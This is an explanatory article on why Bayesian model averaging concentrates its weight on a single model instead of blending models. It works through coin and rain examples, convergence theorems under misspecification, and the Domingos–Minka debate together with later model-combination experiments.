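# Why Bayesian model averaging selects one model instead of combining several

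## What question does Bayesian model averaging answer?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for forecasting from several rival models. The forecaster gives each model a probability of being the right one, revises those probabilities as data come in, and averages the models' forecasts using the probabilities as weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) notes that the economist Edward Leamer described the method in a book as early as 1978. It became popular in the 1990s, once computers could do the calculations, and researchers now use it in fields from economics to ecology and meteorology.

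Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it alone produced all the data. The name suggests a way to blend models into something better than any one of them, but a good blend may need quite different weights.

### Models and their probabilities

A model here is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible set of data. Suppose model A gives every day an 80% chance of rain, whatever happened the day before, and model B gives every day a 20% chance. If the weather over three days is rain, dry, rain, model A assigns that sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and model B assigns it 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032.

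Most models in real use also contain unknown numbers, called parameters. In model C, for example, the chance of rain is the same every day but unknown. The model's prior for this parameter, meaning how plausible each value is before seeing the data, is equal for all values from 0 to 1. The forecaster averages the probability of the record over all these values, which gives 1/12, or about 0.083. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gave to the observed data before anyone saw them. It is well below the 0.148 that C reaches at its best-fitting value, a two-thirds chance of rain, because the average also includes values that fit badly. A and B have no unknown parameters, so their marginal likelihoods are the probabilities they give the record, 0.128 and 0.032.

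The prior model probability, written p(k) for model k, is the probability the forecaster gives that model before the data arrive. Bayes' theorem turns it into a posterior model probability:

$$p(k \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(\text{data} \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

Here p(data | k) is the marginal likelihood of model k. If we leave out C and give A and B a prior probability of one half each, the posterior probability of A is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8, and that of B is 0.2. The calculation is quicker with odds. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, is 4, so even odds become 4 to 1 in favor of A. Prior odds of 9 to 1 against A would become 9 to 4 against, which gives A a probability of about 31%.

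The BMA forecast is then a weighted sum:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_k p(\text{next} \mid \text{data}, k)\,p(k \mid \text{data})$$

For rain on the fourth day, starting from even odds, that comes to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, describe the process that the formulas imply. The first draw picks a model according to the prior model probabilities, and the second picks values for that model's parameters. The model with those values then generates all the data. The posterior probability of model k, such as the weight of 0.8, is the probability, given the data, that the first draw picked model k. This draw happens only once for the whole dataset. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, accordingly takes BMA to presuppose that exactly one of the hypotheses generated everything seen so far, and he calls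 the method "soft model selection".

### Where the sum stands

Write the observations as x₁ to xₙ, and let p_k(x_i) be the probability that model k gives to the i-th of them (given the earlier ones, if the model learns as it goes). Before any data arrive, BMA assigns to the whole record the probability

$$\sum_k p(k) \prod_i p_k(x_i)$$

A combination of the same models, with weights w_k that add up to one, assigns it

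$$\prod_i \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x_i)$$

The two formulas have the same components and differ only in where the sum over models appears. In the BMA formula, the sum is outside the product over observations, so one model generates all the data and we average over which model it might have been. In the combination formula, the sum is inside the product, so the blend generates each observation, as if a model were drawn at random each morning to produce that day's weather.

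Three days are enough to see the difference. With equal prior probabilities, BMA gives rain, dry, rain a probability of 0.5 × 0.128 + 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.080. An equal blend of A and B has a 50% chance of rain each day and gives the record 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying out the blend's product shows where the extra probability comes from. There are eight possible histories of which model made which day's weather:

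| Model behind days 1, 2, 3 | Probability of rain, dry, rain under that history | Prior share in BMA | Prior share in the equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.128 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| B, B, B | 0.032 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| A, B, A | 0.512 | 0 | 1/8 |
| A, B, B | 0.128 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B, B, A | 0.128 | 0 | 1/8 |
| A, A, B | 0.032 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B, A, A | 0.032 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B, A, B | 0.008 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Probability of the record | | 0.080 | 0.125 |

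The history that fits best uses the rainy model on the wet days and the dry model on the dry day, but BMA gives it a prior share of zero. No data can raise that share, because Bayes' theorem multiplies prior shares and zero times anything is zero. The record can only change how BMA divides belief between the first two rows.

The two kinds of weight mean different things, even when their values are close. The posterior probability of 0.8 for A reflects uncertainty about which single model is at work, which more data should remove. The blend's weight is a property of the supposed weather process itself. With two wet days out of three, the best-fitting weight on A is 7/9, which makes the chance of rain two thirds. If the weather really works that way, 7/9 remains the right weight however many more days are observed. A forecaster can estimate this weight in several ways. One is stacking, which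 *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes as choosing the weights whose blend best predicts observations left out of the fitting.

### When no candidate is true

Suppose now that it rains on 60% of days, each day independently of the others. Statisticians call a model, or a set of models, misspecified when it does not contain the process that generated the data. The pair A and B is misspecified because neither model gives a 60% chance of rain. The set of all blends of A and B does contain the process, because a weight of two thirds on A gives exactly 60%. BMA on the pair can forecast 60% at some point, but with enough data its weight settles on A and its forecast on 80%.

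The terms M-closed and M-open go back to *Bayesian Theory* (1994), a textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. As Steel uses them, a problem is M-closed if the true process is one of the candidate models, as it would be here if it rained on 80% of days, and M-open if it is not, as with 60%. Bernardo and Smith divided the second group further. According to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), they reserved "M-open" for problems where a true model exists but nobody can specify it at all. They called a problem M-complete if, as *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) describes it, a true model exists but is too intractable to use in the analysis. The two-way division is mostly enough for BMA, because in both M-complete and M-open problems the forecaster is averaging over candidates that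 did not generate the data.

BMA more or less assumes by default that the true model is on the list of candidates (the M-closed case). Nold and colleagues call this assumption critical to the method and point out that the standard software typically reflects it by starting from a flat prior over the listed models. Steel thinks the M-open case describes economics more realistically, although most of the theory assumes the simpler M-closed case.

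The log score measures how wrong a model is. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Scores nearer zero are better. Model A scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 nats on a wet day and ln 0.2 = −1.61 nats on a dry day. Over rain, dry, rain, its scores add up to −2.06, which is the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, 0.128. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so BMA is comparing total log scores when it compares marginal likelihoods.

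A model's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true process is how far its average log score per observation falls below that of the true process. If it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who knows the true chance averages −0.673 nats a day. Model A averages −0.778, so its KL divergence is 0.105 nats. Model B's is 0.382, so both models are wrong, but A is closer to the truth. The blend with two thirds of the weight on A matches the true chance, so its divergence is zero.

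### Why statisticians recommended it

The original case for BMA was an objection to how data analysts reported their results, and had little to do with combining models. Analysts would try many models, choose one, and report results as though they had never considered any other. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argued in their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* that this practice ignores uncertainty about the choice of model, which leads to overconfidence and to decisions that are riskier than they look.

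In a made-up example, one model predicts that a patient will live another 4 years and a second predicts 8, each with a standard deviation of 1 year. Their posterior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. An analyst who uses only the first model reports a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of 1, while the BMA forecast has a mean of 5.6 years and a standard deviation of 2.2. The BMA variance is the sum of the average variance within the models (1.0) and the variance between their predictions (3.84), which choosing a single model leaves out.

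Disagreement that large does occur in practice. Steel cites work by Durlauf and colleagues that compared 20 models of whether capital punishment deters murder. The models differed in, for example, the form of the regression and the treatment of states with no recorded murders. Their estimates of net lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, so an analyst who reported only one model could have concluded either that executions save lives or that they lead to more deaths.

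The tutorial's own examples also show that even the most probable model can have a low posterior probability. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006), a set of lecture slides on the tutorial, gives the figures. In a trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, a standard stepwise search, which drops variables one at a time, found the most probable model, but that model had only 17% of the posterior probability. A model that other statisticians had chosen for the same data had 5%. In a second example, predicting body fat from 13 measurements, the top model had 14% and the top ten together had 57%. Reporting only the top model in either example would have meant relying on a model that, by the analysts' own calculation, was probably not the right one.

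BMA also predicted somewhat better. In the liver example, the statisticians fitted the models on half the patients and scored them on the other half, using an approximation to the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. BMA scored 217.1, against 220.7 for the stepwise model and 221.6 for the single most probable model. The slides report a 6% advantage over the stepwise model, presumably from dividing the gap of 3.6 nats by the 61 deaths in the test half, which gives about 0.06 nats per death.

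That is a modest gain, as one of the commentators published with Hoeting and colleagues' tutorial noted. The tutorial had pointed out that patients BMA placed in the high-risk group died more often than those the other methods placed there. The commentator added standard errors, giving death rates of 81% ± 5% for BMA, 75% ± 6% for stepwise and 72% ± 6% for the most probable model. He called the comparison "hardly a rousing victory for BMA", though he expected that repeating the split many times would probably make the difference statistically significant. He guessed that averaging should help when there are few observations for each candidate variable, because the choice of model is then uncertain and ignoring that uncertainty does a lot of harm. With tens of thousands of observations and a few dozen variables, he thought, searching through many models to choose one should do little harm.

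## Why do the weights move onto one model when every model is wrong?

With enough data, the uncertainty about which model to choose tends to disappear. The forecaster wants this if one of the candidates is true, but it also happens when all of them are false. An example with a coin and two wrong models of it shows why.

### A coin and two wrong models

A fair coin lands heads half the time, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 on every toss and another gives it 0.7. Each model starts with a prior probability of one half. After a head, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.4 model by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. After a tail, it multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2. One head and one tail therefore multiply the odds by 8/7. Since the coin produces about as many tails as heads, the odds in favor of the 0.4 model grow exponentially, by about 14% for every two tosses.

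| Tosses (half of them heads) | Odds on the 0.4 model | Weight on the 0.4 model | BMA forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.661 | 0.502 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.792 | 0.462 |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 0.966 | 0.410 |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.400 |

Weights of 2/3 on the 0.4 model and 1/3 on the 0.7 model would give a forecast of exactly 0.5. BMA has almost these weights after 10 tosses, but only because the odds in favor of the 0.4 model, which keep rising, happen to be near 2 to 1 at that point. After 100 tosses the forecast is 0.400, which is further from the true 0.5 than the initial forecast of 0.550. Fifty heads in 100 tosses is good evidence for a fair coin, but a fair coin is not one of the candidates, and 0.4 fits the results better than 0.7.

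### The derivation

Let q(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the probabilities that two models give it. Suppose for now that the observations are independent and that neither model has unknown parameters. Taking the logarithm of the posterior odds turns the product over observations into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{p(A \mid \text{data})}{p(B \mid \text{data})} = \ln \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_A(x_i)}{p_B(x_i)}$$

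The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which stay the same however much data arrives. Each term of the sum is the difference between the two models' log scores on one observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the true process:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_A(x_i)}{p_B(x_i)} \;\to\; E_q[\ln p_A(x)] - E_q[\ln p_B(x)] = D_B - D_A$$

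Here D_k is the KL divergence of model k from the true process, E_q[ln q(x)] − E_q[ln p_k(x)]. The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels in D_B − D_A. The posterior odds of A over B are therefore roughly the prior odds times exp(n(D_B − D_A)), which grows exponentially with n if A has the smaller divergence.

For the coin, the divergence of the 0.4 model is ½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.0204 nats per toss. The same sum for the 0.7 model gives 0.0872. The gap is 0.0668, so after 100 tosses the expected log odds in favor of the 0.4 model are 6.7, which corresponds to odds of about 800 to 1.

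This argument holds even if both models are false. The odds in favor of A grow at the rate D_B − D_A, which equals D_B when A is true because D_A is then zero. Two bad models therefore separate as fast as a true model and a slightly false one with the same difference in divergence. The divergences must be finite, however, because a model that gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight at once, no matter how well it predicted before.

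With more than two candidates, the same comparison applies between each of the others and the closest one. BMA's weights therefore end up on a single model, except in a few special cases such as exact ties. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), who make this point in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, trace it to the assumption that exactly one of the models produced the data. Under that assumption, the 0.7 model gets no weight for predicting heads better, because its worse predictions of tails also count.

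The law of large numbers applies to the average per toss, and the total can still be some way from its expected value. For the coin, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 0.63 times the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses it is 6.3, nearly as large as the expected log odds of 6.7, so a real record may differ a lot from the table. The 0.7 model is ahead whenever there are 56 or more heads, which happens about 14% of the time with a fair coin. After 1,000 tosses the expected log odds are 67 with a standard deviation of 20, and the 0.7 model is ahead in only about 0.04% of records.

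### What a lopsided prior changes

The log prior odds are constant, so they can only give one model a head start. Suppose the forecaster begins at 1,000 to 1 against the 0.4 model. The log of 1,000 is 6.9, and the data shift the log odds toward the 0.4 model by 0.0668 per toss on average, so the two models have equal weight after about 103 tosses. Starting from a million to 1 against doubles the delay to about 207 tosses. After that, the weights move onto the 0.4 model just as they did from even odds.

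A forecaster who knew that 0.5 was the right answer could not choose a prior that would keep BMA's forecast there. The forecast lies between 0.45 and 0.55 only while the odds on the 0.4 model are between 1 to 1 and 5 to 1. If heads and tails come up equally often, the odds cross that range in about 24 tosses. A different prior changes when those tosses occur but not how many there are.

The two exceptions are a prior probability of zero and a prior that the analyst keeps changing as the data come in. *Additive Bayesian Variable Selection under Censoring and Misspecification* (Rossell and Rubio, 2021) proves that the probability of the best model tends to 1 in the regression problems it studies, as long as the prior odds against that model do not grow fast enough to cancel the evidence. Any fixed prior odds meet that condition.

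More data will therefore correct a bad prior but generally not a bad set of models. Jewson (2026) makes this comparison in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, and adds that robustness to the prior has nevertheless historically received most of the attention. In the coin example, the prior hardly matters after a few hundred tosses, but the forecast stays wrong by 0.1 however many tosses there are.

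### What "closest" means

The surviving model has the smallest KL divergence, but it need not be the closest in any other sense. Suppose an event happens in 10% of trials, and the candidates give it probabilities of 1% and 25%. The first is off by 9 percentage points and the second by 15, but the first has a divergence of 0.144 nats per trial and the second 0.072. After 100 trials with 10 events, the BMA odds are about 1,300 to 1 in favor of the 25% model. The 1% model has a log loss of 4.6 nats on each event, and its better predictions on the other trials don't make up for that.

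A forecaster judged by squared error would have done better with the 1% model. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) make the general point that the models the posterior concentrates on may not predict best, and their parameters may be far from the values a scientist wants to know. They say the damage from a false model can range from "non-existent to profound".

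*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that using a wrong model can be harmless. An analyst who fits a flexible regression curve and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution can still recover the right curve, because the distribution in the model that is closest to the truth has the true curve.

Rossell and Rubio studied survival data, in which some patients leave the study before the event of interest, so their survival times are unknown. They describe cases where the model with the highest likelihood may include a variable that is unrelated to survival but helps predict when patients leave. That model can also omit an effective treatment. For instance, if the treatment only begins to help after the study ends, the data don't show its effect, and the weights settle on a model without it. So even a weight close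 to 1 doesn't guarantee that a model's variables are the ones that matter for survival.

### The general theorem

The reasoning from the coin example, which has two fixed models, carries over with some extra conditions to most statistical models, which contain a continuous range of possibilities. Berk (1966) proved the classic result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior distribution for a parameter is eventually confined to a set of values that he called the asymptotic carrier, now described as the values with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is incorrect, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under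 which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a more general version that covers models with infinitely many parameters. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one true distribution, which may lie outside the set of candidates. Let P\* be the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence. Their result is that the posterior probability of all candidates more than any fixed distance from P\* tends to zero, for a suitable measure of distance. Apart from a technical requirement on the likelihood ratios, it has three main conditions:

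- The divergence of P\* from the truth is finite.
- The prior gives some probability to every neighborhood of P\*, however small, where a neighborhood consists of candidates that predict almost as well as P\* does.
- The set of candidates is not too complex. Kleijn and van der Vaart call this the entropy condition, and it limits how many groups of distributions it takes to cover all the rivals to P\*.

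The last condition limits the complexity of the set to rule out chance fits. The posterior probability of any one rival, or of any finite list of rivals, falls exponentially fast relative to that of P\*. But if there are infinitely many rivals, there may always be some that happen to fit the noise in the data so far, and together they could keep a large share of the posterior probability.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a short proof that separates what the second and third conditions do. The condition on the prior is enough to eliminate any group of distributions that is closed under blending, if every member is further from the truth than P\* by at least some fixed amount. The set of all distributions away from P\* is usually not closed under blending, so the proof has to cover it with many such groups. The paper also gives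 an example in which the posterior does not concentrate around the closest distribution, even though the prior satisfies the basic condition and gives some probability to every ordinary neighborhood of that distribution.

BMA is usually applied to a short list of models, where most of this complication does not arise. If the models have no free parameters and one is strictly closest to the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on that model as long as its prior probability is not zero and the divergences are finite.

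### Models with free parameters

A model with unknown parameters enters the comparison through its marginal likelihood. Its divergence is then that of its best parameter values, but averaging over the prior has a cost. After n observations, only values within a distance of roughly 1/√n of the best fit still predict the record well. The share of the prior on those values shrinks at the same rate, and the logarithm of 1/√n is −½ ln n. Each free parameter therefore costs about half of ln n:

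$$\ln \frac{p(\text{data} \mid A)}{p(\text{data} \mid B)} \approx n(D_B - D_A) - \frac{d_A - d_B}{2} \ln n$$

Here d_A and d_B are the numbers of parameters, and D_A and D_B are the divergences at each model's best parameter values. The approximation leaves out random fluctuations, which can still be large, and a constant that depends on the priors.

We can measure the penalty by comparing the 0.4 model with a second model in which the chance of heads is unknown, with a flat prior from 0 to 1. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the second model's best value, 0.5, fits better than 0.4 by 2.04 nats. The penalty for averaging over the prior is 2.08 nats, so the two models are almost level. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the advantage in fit is 20.4 nats, while the penalty has only risen to 3.2. The odds are then about 29 million to 1 for the second model.

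If a parameter improves the fit, the improvement eventually outweighs the penalty for including it, because the improvement grows with n and the penalty only with ln n. A superfluous parameter never overcomes its penalty, but a model that includes it loses weight slowly. For a fair coin, the flat-prior model and a model that fixes the chance of heads at 0.5 both contain the truth, so only the penalty separates them. If half the tosses are heads, the odds in favor of the simpler model are about 8 to 1 after 100 tosses, 25 to 1 after 1,000 and 80 to 1 after 10,000.

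Rossell and Rubio derive how fast models lose weight when the candidates are survival models that may all be false. A model that lacks something useful for prediction loses weight exponentially, while a model that has everything useful plus some extra parameters loses it only as a power of n. Misspecification doesn't change the second rate, but they expect it usually to slow the first, because two models from a wrong family tend to differ less in fit than two from the right one.

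A parameter's prior also affects the model weights more than it affects the estimate of the parameter. Under the standard prior that Rossell and Rubio consider, making the prior variance 100 times larger lowers a model's log odds by another 2.3 nats for each parameter, which is a factor of 10 in the odds. Like the effect of lopsided prior model probabilities, this extra penalty doesn't grow with the data, so a steady advantage in fit eventually overcomes it.

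### When observations depend on each other

The derivation used independent observations, but it needs only that the average difference in log score settles down. Gelman and Shalizi state the result for dependent data with a divergence rate, which compares the probabilities that a model and the true process give to the whole sequence and divides the expected log ratio by its length. If d(θ) is this rate for a candidate θ and d\* is the lowest rate available, then under fairly mild conditions

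$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \approx p(\theta)\, e^{-n(d(\theta) - d^*)}$$

This has the same form as before. A model that captures the dependence correctly benefits, because each forecast can use earlier observations.

Often, though, all the candidates ignore the dependence. Suppose a clerk enters every toss of the fair coin ten times, and the 0.4 and 0.7 models treat each entry as a separate toss. After 100 entries, the expected log odds in favor of the 0.4 model are still 6.7, the same as for 100 real tosses. But there were only ten real tosses, and 38% of the time six or more of them land heads, which puts the 0.7 model ahead by at least 348 to 1. The dependence doesn't change how fast the weights concentrate on average, but it makes it much less certain which model they concentrate on. BMA cannot correct for this if none of the models allows for the dependence.

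BMA can be slow to switch models when the process changes. Suppose the coin is fair for 1,000 tosses and then starts landing heads 70% of the time, so that the 0.7 model becomes exactly right. At the switch, the expected log odds are 67 in favor of the 0.4 model. Each new toss reduces them by only 0.184 on average, so the 0.7 model takes about 363 tosses to catch up, and for most of that time BMA keeps forecasting 0.4. If the process keeps changing so that the average never settles, the formula no longer identifies a winning model. Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend some of their results to independent observations from different distributions, but describe that part of their work as preliminary.

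### Updating without a true model

The concentration is well established, so recent theory has mostly looked for a better way to update when the model is false. Jewson's review starts from Bissiri and colleagues' justification of Bayes' theorem, which does not require a true model. They show that the posterior is the distribution over the parameters that minimizes the sum of the average loss on the data, measured by the negative log score, and the KL divergence from the prior. Anyone who accepts this sum as the right thing to minimize can use the posterior without believing the model. This justification changes what the posterior means but not its formula, so the weights still concentrate on one model.

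One common change to the formula guards against overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. Statisticians call w the learning rate. In the coin example, setting w = 0.5 halves every term in the sum. The odds after 100 tosses are then 28 to 1 instead of 794 to 1, but they reach 794 to 1 after 200 tosses. A fixed learning rate therefore slows the weights' move onto one model but does not prevent it.

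The second change replaces the log score with another loss. Jewson explains that the log score makes inference sensitive to outliers, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero. This is why the 1% model above lost its weight. With squared error, the weights in that example would move onto the 1% model instead. They would still end up on one model, because each model's loss is still added up separately over the whole record.

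## What did Domingos find, and what did Minka reply?

Pedro Domingos encountered this concentration of weights in 1997, while finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Irvine. He worked on programs that learn from examples how to classify new cases, such as whether a patient has a disease. These programs often do better if they learn several models and combine their predictions by voting. Domingos found that cruder methods of weighting the votes usually did better than BMA, even though BMA was the best method in theory.

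### Four applications in rule learning

Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, tried BMA on models made of if-then rules. He first combined whole sets of rules that a program had learned from different parts of the data, and then the separate rules that applied to a single case. BMA was less accurate than simpler methods in both applications. In two other applications, rules for trading foreign exchange and concepts defined by several conditions that must all hold, he averaged over every possible rule and typically got the same result as from the single best-fitting rule.

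In all four applications, Domingos found that BMA gave very unequal weights to models whose accuracy hardly differed, and that most of the models, often all but one, had no influence on the result. This happened even in the last two, where the data were very noisy and the samples were small to medium-sized, so one would expect a lot of uncertainty about which rule was right. He thought that voting helps mainly because the effects of chance in each model's training data partly cancel out, which can't happen if only one model counts.

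His thesis of the same year, *A Unified Approach to Concept Learning*, describes how he weighted rule sets learned from separate parts of a database. Every rule set has the same prior probability. For each training example, Domingos finds the rule that classifies it and calculates the share of that rule's examples that belong to the same class as the example. If a rule classifies ten examples, nine of them positive, each positive example contributes a factor of 0.9 and the negative one a factor of 0.1. The rule set's likelihood is the product of these factors over all the examples.

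This differs in two ways from BMA as defined earlier. First, the class frequencies come from the same examples used for scoring, with no averaging over a prior. Second, each rule set is scored on its own part of the database, whereas Bayes' theorem compares models on the same data. A rule set can therefore gain weight because its part of the database happened to be easy.

### Is bagging an approximation to BMA?

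Bagging was the most popular of the cruder methods. It draws cases at random from the training data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new training set as large as the original. On average, 63% of the original cases appear in the new set, some of them more than once. Bagging learns a model from this set and repeats the process, and each resulting model gets one vote.

In *Why Does Bagging Work?*, Domingos tested whether equal votes work because they roughly approximate BMA. He used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features, and grew 25 trees for each of 26 public datasets. If bagging were a rough approximation to BMA, replacing the equal votes with posterior probabilities should have improved it. He calculated those probabilities in several ways, and all of them did worse than equal votes on a large majority of the datasets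 (19 of 26, for example) and worse on average. The results were similar with 10, 50 and 100 trees.

Equal votes could still be Bayesian if the prior favored trees with more training errors by just enough to cancel the evidence. That prior would make sense if the trees that fit their training data best did worst on new cases. Domingos compared each tree's error on its own training sample with its error on the cases left out of it. The correlation was positive in all but four of the datasets, so trees that fit better usually predicted better.

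Domingos's other hypothesis was that bagging changes which models the program can arrive at. Decision-tree programs prefer simple trees, while a vote of 25 trees is equivalent to one very complicated tree. To test this, he generated a large number of random cases, had the bagged trees classify them, and trained a single model on the answers. On nearly all the datasets where bagging had helped, this model also beat the ordinary single model. It achieved about 60% of bagging's improvement on average and was typically two to six times as complex as the ordinary model. He concluded that bagging works at least partly by correcting too strong a preference for simple models.

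### The overfitting paper

*Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000) compared BMA with bagging and with partitioning, which trains each model on a separate part of the data. BMA's error rates were consistently higher. The slides for *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) reproduce Domingos's results for 26 datasets. On average, bagging classified 78.68% of cases correctly, a single model 76.89% and BMA 76.55%, so BMA did no better than training one model. Bagging was more accurate than BMA on 19 datasets and less accurate on five, with two ties.

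Domingos blamed overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in new cases. He found that BMA had a marked tendency to overfit, although researchers had believed that it solved or avoided the problem.

### Minka's reply

Minka answered in a two-page note. The online copy is dated December 2002, though Monteith and colleagues cite it as December 2000. Domingos's results did not surprise Minka. He thought BMA's only flaw was "the belief that it is an algorithm for model combination", and that, as a method of soft model selection, it was bound to end up favoring a single hypothesis.

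His example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle is also a hypothesis, which says that the points inside it are "o" and the points outside it are "x". All three hypotheses are false, but an equal vote among them is always right:

| The point lies inside | True class | Which circle is wrong | Equal vote |
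|---|---|---|---|
| no circle | x | none | x, by 3 to 0 |
| one circle | x | the circle that contains it | x, by 2 to 1 |
| two circles | o | the circle that misses it | o, by 2 to 1 |
| all three circles | o | none | o, by 3 to 0 |

At most one circle is wrong at any point, so the other two can always outvote it. BMA starts with equal weights and is therefore perfectly accurate at first. But Minka placed the circles slightly asymmetrically, and the topmost one makes slightly fewer mistakes than the others. As the training set grows, BMA shifts its weight onto that circle and becomes less accurate on new points.

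A difference of one mistake can break the equal vote. Suppose the forecaster assumes that the true hypothesis misclassifies 20% of points at random. Each point that one circle gets right and another gets wrong then multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A circle with at least one fewer mistake than each of the other two has a weight of at least 4/6, or two thirds, so it outvotes them together. BMA then repeats that circle's answers, including its mistakes. The vote remains perfect only while at least two circles are tied for the fewest mistakes, and ties become rarer as data accumulates.

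Minka adds that BMA will eventually put all its weight on the better hypothesis even if the error rates are as close as 20% and 19.99%. This can take a long time, though. With the same assumed 20% noise, the expected log odds in favor of the better hypothesis grow by only 0.00014 nats per case. Over 10,000 cases, the expected lead is 1.4 nats, but if the two hypotheses never err on the same case, chance typically moves the log odds by about 88 nats in either direction. By then BMA will almost certainly have put nearly all its weight on one hypothesis, but that hypothesis is only slightly more likely to be the better one than the worse one. The expected lead matches the typical size of the chance movement only after about 40 million cases.

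Minka proposed keeping the Bayesian method and changing the hypotheses. The forecaster assumes that some weighted combination of the circles generated the data, and applies BMA to the combinations. Minka says this converges to the equal vote in the circles example. The data can support that answer because a weighting misclassifies points only if it gives one circle more than half the vote.

The circles example proves that BMA can get worse with more data even when the calculation is correct, but not that this happened in Domingos's experiments. Minka wrote only that such a mismatch "may be to blame" in all of Domingos's results, and he did not rerun the experiments. He also thought benchmark collections were a poor way to study an algorithm, because they measure how well it copes with the quirks of real data rather than how well it uses the assumptions it was designed for. That's a fair objection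 to calling BMA flawed based on 26 datasets, but it also leaves his own explanation of those results untested.

Minka cited Domingos's bagging paper as evidence that combination works by enriching the set of hypotheses. That explanation fits the example of the circles better than it fits Domingos's paper. No single circle can reproduce the vote of three circles, but a single decision tree can reproduce the vote of 25 trees if it is large enough. Bagging gave Domingos's program access to trees that it could already represent but would otherwise have passed over, which is a smaller change than adding hypotheses that it could not represent.

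### A test on 50 datasets

About a decade later, Monteith and colleagues tested Minka's explanation. They used Domingos's 26 datasets and added 24 more, because the original 26 were too few to settle whether the differences in accuracy were significant. For each dataset they grew ten decision trees by bagging and applied BMA to them. They then considered every way of giving each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 weightings. They gave each weighting the same prior probability and averaged over the weightings by their posterior probabilities. They call this method Bayesian model combination.

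They also tested boosting, which trains its trees one after another and concentrates on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Two of the 50 datasets, called yeast and cmc, have a large effect on the averages, so the last column leaves them out:

| Method | Mean accuracy on 50 datasets (%) | Without yeast and cmc (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37 | 83.5 |
| Bagging | 82.79 | 83.9 |
| Boosting | 83.62 | 84.9 |
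| BMA | 81.64 | 83.5 |
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93 | 85.1 |

The order is what Minka would have predicted, with BMA last and combination first. But the paper's claim that even this simple form of combination "outperforms" bagging and boosting is too strong. Monteith and colleagues ranked the five methods on each dataset and compared the average ranks, counting a difference as significant if it exceeded 0.87. Combination's average rank was better than the single tree's by 1.26 and BMA's by 1.25, but better than bagging's by only 0.81 and boosting's by 0.18. A second version, which uses random sampling to search for good weightings, averaged 84.02%. It reached the threshold against bagging (0.87) but not against boosting (0.29).

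Most of bagging's average lead over BMA also comes from two datasets, yeast and cmc, which account for 0.81 of the 1.15 points. The two methods have identical accuracy on 18 of the 50 datasets, BMA is ahead on nine, and bagging is ahead on 23. Two of those 23, bupa and liver-disorders, have identical results for every method and look like the same data under two names. If we count them once, bagging leads by 22 to 9. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. So bagging probably has an advantage here, but a small one on most datasets.

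Concentration on one tree can't easily explain the two extreme results, which were on the yeast and cmc datasets. On yeast, BMA was right 31.20% of the time, while a single tree was right 56.00% of the time. If BMA had put all its weight on one reasonable tree, it should have scored near the single tree. Its score equals the share of the most common class in the yeast data (463 of 1,484 cases), which a program would get by always predicting that class. On cmc, BMA scored 41.96%, compared with 52.14% for a single tree.

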